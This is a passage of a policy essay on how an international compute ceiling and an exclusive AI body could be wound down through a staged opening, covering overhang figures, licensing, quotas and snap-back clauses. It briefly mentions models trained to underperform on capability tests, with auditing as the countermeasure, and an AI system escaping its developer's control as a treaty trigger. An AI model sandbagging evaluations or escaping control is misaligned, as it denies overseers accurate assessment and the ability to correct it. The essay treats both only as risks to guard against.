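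If a research ban kept a method from being discovered, outsiders would have to begin the research after the ban ended, whereas under Plan A the method would be known but off-limits, and they could look up the results. However, to enforce a research ban, governments would have to monitor what scientists study and publish, which is more intrusive than counting chips and much harder to verify. The ban would also block some research that would have made AI safer or cheaper for ordinary users.

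The draft restricts how chips are used more tightly than how many exist. Factories could keep making chips as long as inspectors tracked each one to a monitored site. Unless governments also limited production, the stock could keep growing, though more slowly than it would with better designs. The existing stock is large enough for runs far above the ceiling.

Stopping all legal progress also gives hidden projects more time to overtake legal ones. A secret cluster of 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, 100 times the legal limit, in about a month. If its researchers also improved their methods by one or two orders of magnitude over ten years, they might have the most advanced AI in the world. Under Plan A, the same cluster would probably remain far behind because legal projects would keep advancing. An exclusive body that kept advancing would reduce this danger in the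 same way, even if no one else made progress.

### What would be left for outsiders

We can compare the designs using the earlier five-year example if we assume that their restrictions apply only to outsiders and that the exclusive body can obtain whatever it needs. With only a fixed ceiling, outsiders gain 2.0 OOM from hardware and 2.4 from methods. The last two columns show how far outsiders overshoot the slow body (2.0) and the moderate one (3.5).

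| Restriction on outsiders | Chips at the opening | Methods at the opening | Overhang | Past slow body | Past moderate body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training ceiling only | Many more | Better, half already in use | 3.2 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Plan A's ban on using new methods | Many more | Better, none in use | 4.4 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Davidson's limit on chips | About the same | Better, half already in use | 1.2 | 0.4 | none |
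| MIRI's research ban, chip-making continues | More | About the same | up to 2.0 | none | none |
| Research ban and limit on chips | About the same | About the same | close to 0 | none | none |

The second row is stricter than the real Plan A, which would let companies use their extra chips for larger models. That would reduce the overhang from 4.4 to 2.4 without changing the overshoot. The row for Davidson's design may also be too high, because methods would probably improve more slowly without more chips for experiments. But both rows with a limit on chips leave out hardware that companies had already installed but not yet used for their largest possible run.

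On these figures, limiting outsiders' chips reduces the jump more than forbidding them to use better methods. Banning methods that outsiders already know makes the overhang larger, although governments might still want such a ban to keep permitted models from becoming dangerous before the monopoly ends.

Plan A's best arguments for more chips apply to the exclusive body rather than to outsiders. The body could use a growing stock to stay ahead of hidden projects, build large models whose reasoning people can read, and run AI systems that do safety research. Under Plan A, several competing companies need the chips, so expanding compute also gives potential violators more of them. A monopoly can get the same benefits without outside companies owning more chips, though computing would be scarce and expensive for outside customers.

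The main worry would then be the stock inside the body. If a host government seized it, or a company hired to run it kept the hardware after the contract ended, one actor would have both the most chips and the best methods. Davidson's figures for a faster explosion would apply to that actor more than to anyone else, and mutual destruction would be hard to arrange because one side would hold most of the world's frontier hardware.

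An exclusive body would be better placed than a government under Plan A to deal with an outsider who broke the rules. Plan A brings several companies to about the same level, so one that cheats takes the lead almost immediately. Under a monopoly, an outsider who cheated would usually have to catch up with the body first, so detecting the violation a few days late would be less likely to be fatal. That advantage shrinks if the body has moved slowly, and in the table a slow body would be behind what outsiders could build even with their chips frozen.

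## How could the opening be spread out?

Even if governments limit outsiders' chips during the exclusive phase, some overhang will probably remain when that phase ends. Stein-Perlman listed a sudden reversal as one of the conditions for rapid progress after a restriction, so the obvious remedy is to end the monopoly gradually. The simplest way is to keep a limit on outsiders after the opening begins and raise it in steps.

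### How fast would the ceiling have to rise?

Outsiders' chips and methods keep improving during the opening, so the ceiling has to rise faster than their potential does. Let D be the overhang on the first day, g the yearly growth in what outsiders could build, and r the yearly rise in what they are allowed to build, all in OOM of effective compute. The gap shrinks by r − g each year, so:

years until the gap closes = D / (r − g)

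In the five-year example, D is 3.2 and g is 0.88, of which 0.4 comes from hardware and 0.48 from methods. The last column assumes that governments stop the growth of outsiders' hardware during the opening.

| Yearly rise in the ceiling | Chips and methods improve (g = 0.88) | Only methods improve (g = 0.48) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 OOM | never | 8 years |
| 1.0 OOM | 27 years | 6 years |
| 1.5 OOM | 5 years | 3 years |
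| 2.5 OOM | 2 years | 1.6 years |

If the ceiling rises no faster than g, the gap never closes, even though outsiders' models improve every year. If it rises by 1.0 OOM a year, roughly the pace of recent AI progress, the opening takes 27 years. To finish within about five years, governments must let outsiders advance faster than the industry does today, unless they also hold back chips.

Outsiders don't permanently lose anything if the opening is spread out. With a rise of 1.5 OOM a year, after five years they reach the same point as they would have with a sudden opening followed by five years of growth at the old pace.

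A treaty would probably state the ceiling in FLOP, and that limit can rise more slowly than r because better methods supply the rest. In the example, the largest legal run starts 2.0 OOM below the largest run outsiders could do, which grows by 0.4 OOM a year. To close that gap in five years, governments would have to raise the FLOP limit by about 0.8 OOM, or sixfold, each year.

After a monopoly, governments can also raise the ceiling quickly at first and then more slowly, which would make little sense after a pause. Suppose the moderate body, at 3.5 OOM, keeps advancing by 0.7 OOM a year. If governments first raise the ceiling by 2.5 OOM a year, outsiders catch up with the body after about 15 months, and until then they reach only levels that the body has already tested. Governments could then slow the rise to 1.5 OOM a year, so that outsiders move through the untested levels at the lower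 speed. The whole opening would take about three years instead of five.

Governments could be stricter and never raise the ceiling above what the body has tested. This would prevent overshoot, but the outsiders' potential would grow faster than the body's 0.7 OOM a year, so an overhang would keep building.

The size of each step matters too. If developers need six months to test a new system, two 0.75-OOM steps a year are better than one 1.5-OOM step. And if governments leave the hardest steps until last, as importing countries did with textile quotas, the opening will still end in a jump.

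They would also need rules for counting training compute. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* gives the example of a 10^27 FLOP training limit, where a developer that distils a model from a larger one must add the larger model's training compute to its own total. Outsiders who learned from the exclusive body's models would then go over their limit immediately. This rule prevents evasion, but governments might want an exception for the catch-up part of the opening, since distillation does little to help anyone overshoot.

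### Agreeing on each step

The closest published proposal is Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for a deal between the United States and China. In the scenario, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes it, companies in both countries train models under a capability limit, which the two governments raise at the same time and rate. People everywhere can use the resulting systems. In the mid-2030s the governments stop raising the limit at about the level of the best human experts, and use AI systems of that level for safety research until around 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the pause can continue indefinitely if the research hasn't succeeded by then.

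A limit on capability is closer to what governments care about than a limit on FLOP, but capability is harder to measure. *How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposals for domestic regulation, suggests measuring it with something like Epoch AI's index, with some private tests that companies can't prepare for. A company might still train its models to do badly on the tests on purpose. Auditors could look for this by training the model further on the tested tasks and seeing whether hidden ability appears.

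Measurement wouldn't settle what to do when governments disagree about the result. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises Plan A for having no procedure for this, and takes an example from the scenario. In 2031 a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think it is fine, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban on both sides. The critic argues that international agreements are supposed to replace this kind of contest with something more predictable, as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedure is meant to do. A government would hesitate to let a rival destroy its data centres without knowing how the two would settle less serious disputes. The critic also suspects that Plan A lacks a procedure because any voting rule that suited the United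 States would tend not to suit China.

In a reply to the essay, a member of the AI Futures Project says the team debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better procedure. He argues that open research and the threat of mutual destruction would improve on the present situation, even if governments had to improvise case by case. This is a reasonable defence of a plan meant mainly to stop a race, but a weaker one of a staged opening, which consists largely of case-by-case decisions. With two steps a year for five years, governments would have about ten occasions to disagree over the ceiling.

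*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft, has more of a procedure for changing its rules. Its technical body tests the models that developers train legally and can use the results to revise the thresholds, unless the Executive Council vetoes the change. Amendments to the agreement itself need a consensus of the council, whose first members are the United States and China.

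If each rise in the ceiling needs a consensus, one member can block it forever. The ceiling could instead rise on a fixed schedule unless governments vote to stop it, so that it keeps rising when they disagree. A schedule protects better against a permanent monopoly, because the members of an exclusive body would profit from keeping others out. But it is safe only if the procedure for stopping it works.

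### Admitting a few developers at a time

Governments could lift the ceiling for a few licensed developers and keep it for the rest. Plan A has governments license their own companies, but the idea of admitting developers in batches comes from other industries, such as satellites, where American regulators gradually let in Intelsat's rivals. National regulators would choose the developers, and international inspectors would check that everyone else stayed under the ceiling.

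The AI Futures Project suggests one possible licence condition. Governments would give several independent risk assessors the same access to a company as its employees have. The assessors would estimate the chance that the company causes a catastrophe in the coming period, and the company would have to keep this below a maximum, such as 1% a month. That is enormous by the standards of aviation or any other industry. The project derives the 1% figure from the estimates Gan borrowed for his model, a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed and about 40% with outside risk assessments.

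The number of licences matters a great deal under such a rule. If the risks are independent, three companies at 1% a month each have a combined 40% chance of causing a catastrophe within 17 months. For ten companies the chance is:

1 − 0.99^(10 × 17) = 82%

So regulators would have to lower each company's limit as they licensed more companies, or set a total limit and divide it among them. The earliest licensees would resist both.

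Licensing could also fail for political and commercial reasons. Companies would press the assessors to find their systems safe, and a government could use vague risk estimates to punish a company it disliked. The first licensees might also gain a lead that the others could never close, especially if their AI took over AI research while competitors were waiting. Governments could license companies from several countries in the first batch so that no single country held that lead. They could also require licensees to sell model access to companies still waiting.

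### Limiting what outsiders do with their chips

Governments could also let everyone in at once but limit how much of their computing power goes into training. One method is a tradable quota, as in emissions trading. Governments cap total training compute, issue permits for it, and let developers trade them. Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A uses a similar system to hold growth to one doubling a year. In the five-year example, this limit would slow hardware growth from 0.4 to 0.3 OOM a year. With the ceiling rising by 1.5 OOM a year, the opening would then take 4.4 years instead of 5.2.

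To enforce the quota, inspectors would have to know where nearly all the chips are and what they are being used for. Even then, the quota would limit only the total, so the richest company could buy up permits and use them all on one huge model. To prevent that, governments would need a separate limit for each developer.

Séb Krier, an AI policy specialist, objects to the whole approach. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, quotes him as arguing that a small elite would decide which research to allow and would create scarcity for the state to profit from. He compares using a ceiling to spread AI more widely to using rent control to increase the housing supply. The AI Futures Project replies that Plan A has no central planner, that American and Chinese regulators would ban only the most dangerous research, and that anyone could inspect the evidence behind their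 decisions.

The reply deals with central planning better than with scarcity. In Plan A the proceeds fund a dividend to citizens, and a government that depended on this income would have a reason to keep permits scarce. During an opening, keeping them scarce would mean raising the ceiling more slowly than safety required.

A second method is to reserve chips for other work. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for published safety research. This leaves 5% for making models more capable, and the project assumes that the safety research adds as much capability as another 5% would. If a company would otherwise spend 50% of its compute on capability research, the rule cuts this to the equivalent of 10%. The project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in compute would slow an intelligence explosion by a factor of six,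 which implies that this fivefold cut would slow it by a factor of about 3.5.

But a fixed share becomes less restrictive as companies buy more chips. If their hardware grows by 0.4 OOM a year, then after 21 months a tenth of their compute will be as much as half of it was at the start. The proposal's modelling also shows that most of the extra time from a fixed share comes while AI is still relatively weak, when the time is less useful. That is awkward for an opening, because governments would be loosening the rule just as systems became more dangerous.

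Auditors inside the companies would have to check how they use their chips. A customer might generate training data with a model and sell it back to the developer, so the proposal has companies promise not to buy such data or train on their customers' data. The companies could still prepare data before the rule took effect.

Governments could also buy surplus chips, an idea that comes more from farm policy than from AI policy. According to MIRI's draft, 16 H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, the 20 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would cost about $600 billion. Governments might need to buy only some of them, and the exclusive body could use the chips they bought. But a guaranteed buyer would encourage factories to make even more chips, as guaranteed prices have encouraged farmers to overproduce.

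A less burdensome rule would restrict which AI systems may help with AI research, rather than restricting chips. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then usually get a model before its maker could use it to build the next one. This rule seems well suited to an opening because it would have little effect if progress is ordinary and the most effect if AI research begins to accelerate itself. However, auditors would have to decide what counts as AI research, much of which looks like ordinary programming.

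### Giving others a head start

An exclusive body can prepare the world for the opening in a way that nobody can during a pause, because it already has systems like the ones outsiders will build. It could publish its safety methods a year or two beforehand, while the ceiling still applies to outsiders. Outsiders could then practise on their permitted models and find out which methods they had misunderstood.

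Plan A goes much further. According to 80,000 Hours, it would also have developers publish their model designs and training methods. If an exclusive body did that, outsiders' potential would rise on opening day.

The AI Futures Project's plan for domestic regulation includes a compromise that the body could adopt. Researchers publish their results and code by default but may withhold details that would reveal a model's design, and auditors rule on anything else the researchers want to withhold. The more researchers have to publish, the less they will want to experiment on their best systems, which makes the safety research less relevant. Tests are probably the best thing to publish first, because an outsider can use a test for deception without learning how the exclusive body trained the model the test was designed for.

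The body could also give access to its systems first to defenders, the people who maintain banks, power grids, hospitals and widely used software. Computer security researchers commonly tell a software maker about a flaw before they publish it, and early access for defenders would apply the same principle to a whole AI system. The body would have to enforce the restriction itself, by running the model on its own machines and choosing who may use it.

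A single company could do the same in an open market, but its restriction wouldn't bind a competitor that built an equally capable model. An exclusive body could give defenders a much longer head start. In the five-year example, outsiders begin 2.3 OOM below the moderate body. If the ceiling rises by 1.5 OOM a year, outsiders need about 18 months to reach the level the body had on opening day, and defenders could use systems of that level during all of that time. After a sudden opening, a well-prepared company might reach that level in only half a year. If the body is the slow one, with a lead of 0.8 OOM, the staged opening gives defenders only about six months.

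Early access helps most where defenders can repair a weakness once they know about it. According to MIRI's draft, this may not always be possible, because some attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, may be cheap to carry out and extremely hard to defend against. Early access also wouldn't help much if the danger came from the AI's own goals, and giving the system to hospitals and power companies first could then make things worse.

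### Putting the ceiling back

If something goes wrong during the opening, governments will want to halt the opening quickly. A treaty could include a clause that restores an earlier ceiling after an agreed warning sign, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control. China's terms for joining the World Trade Organization included a similar safeguard for textiles, though importing countries used it only after imports had begun to surge.

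Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, if a party complained of serious non-compliance, United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no single permanent member could veto their return. An AI treaty could likewise restore the ceiling unless governments voted to continue the opening.

Thirty days may be far too long if AI is doing AI research. MIRI's draft gives a state only 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council orders a special inspection, the state must let inspectors in within 24 hours. But the council can order one only by consensus, which could be hard to reach if the suspected state is a member.

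Stopping the companies might be the easier part. The simplest option in AI Futures Project's domestic plan is to make them use all their compute to serve customers with existing models, which halts frontier training but lets them keep earning money. The project thinks the US government could order this with almost no preparation. An international version would need inspectors already in place in every country with large data centres.

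Restoring the ceiling would stop developers from training the next system, but it would not remove the one they had already trained. If the developer had published that system's weights, nobody could withdraw them. MIRI's draft makes the same point about a late pause, which would require governments to control inference as well as training. A treaty could forbid developers to release weights during the early steps, so that they could still withdraw their models.

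Stopping for a false alarm also enlarges the overhang. Each year that the ceiling stays frozen adds 0.88 OOM to the gap in the five-year example, and closing the gap then takes an extra 17 months if the ceiling rises at 1.5 OOM a year. Governments would therefore have more to worry about when they considered restarting.

### Does the MIRI draft have an exit plan?

Supporters of Plan A complain that the MIRI draft explains how to stop AI development but not how to start it again. They worry that the world would wait for decades and then rush. The draft lists some possible conditions for lifting its restrictions, including a field of safety research with years of success, agreement among experts that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored AI project that proceeds cautiously. But it leaves the details open and describes its final stage, in which the world safely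 builds superintelligence, in a single sentence.

Defenders of the draft reply that it creates an international authority that can change the rules. The authority can allow a system once researchers make a credible case that it is safe, and the people deciding then will be better able to judge because they will know more than we do now. On this view, whoever controls the restriction can still choose a slow exit later, so the fear of a sudden takeoff after a long pause is not an argument against pausing. One defender adds that Plan A doesn't really have more of an exit plan than this.

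Plan A's proponents answer that an authority approving one system after another would be running Plan A, but later. In the meantime, the draft's restrictions would have slowed the safety research that the exit depends on. They worry most that the authority might no longer be in control when the time came to approve systems. They report that such an agreement often broke down in war games.

As the defenders say, a long restriction doesn't have to end quickly, but the longer it lasts, the longer a slow exit takes. In the earlier example, a ten-year phase leaves an overhang of 6.4 OOM, and closing it would take about ten more years with a ceiling that rises by 1.5 OOM a year. MIRI's ban on research would keep the overhang smaller if governments enforced it well.

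If governments met the condition about a monitored project by creating a single project and forbidding all others, an exclusive body would replace MIRI's pause, and governments would then have to plan how to end that body's monopoly too.

### Holding the agreement together

All of these methods need monitoring and cooperation to continue after the monopoly ends. A five-year monopoly followed by a five-year opening would need ten years of both. Astral Codex Ten treats the collapse of the arrangement as the biggest risk of moving too slowly, and points to arms control as a comparison. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years before the United States left. The START treaties between the United States and Russia held for decades, but were suspended in 2023 over tensions about Ukraine and expired in 2026.

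Monitoring would become easier in one respect as the ceiling rises, because a developer would need more chips to break it and inspectors could ignore larger clusters. The supply of chips also gives governments some leverage. The UN's *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) notes that TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. It also warns that developers' own reports can't replace outside inspection. Despite its expertise, the exclusive body would be a poor choice of inspector because it would be judging when its own competitors could enter the market.

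Keeping states in the agreement is harder. According to *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025), a state that can't develop frontier AI can either rely on foreign systems, whose owners may steal its data or withhold their best models, or limit its use of AI and fall behind. A staged opening could eventually give such a state a way out, but it would have to wait while others go first.

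MIRI's draft has rules to discourage states from leaving. A state has to give 12 months' notice and hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable before it leaves. If it then tries to build superintelligence, the others may sabotage or attack its facilities. The draft acknowledges that such threats can fail, since North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. The threats would also be less believable during an opening, because governments would already have said that everyone will soon be allowed to do what the departing state is doing.

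The temptation to leave would be greatest at the start. On the first day of the five-year example, a state that ignored the ceiling could build a system 3.2 OOM beyond what the others were allowed. Halfway through, the advantage would be 1.6 OOM. Raising the ceiling fastest at the beginning would shrink that advantage sooner, and if the exclusive body had moved quickly, outsiders would still be within the range it had already tested. If it had moved slowly, governments would have to choose between a fast start that went beyond that range and a slow one that gave every waiting state more to gain by leaving first.
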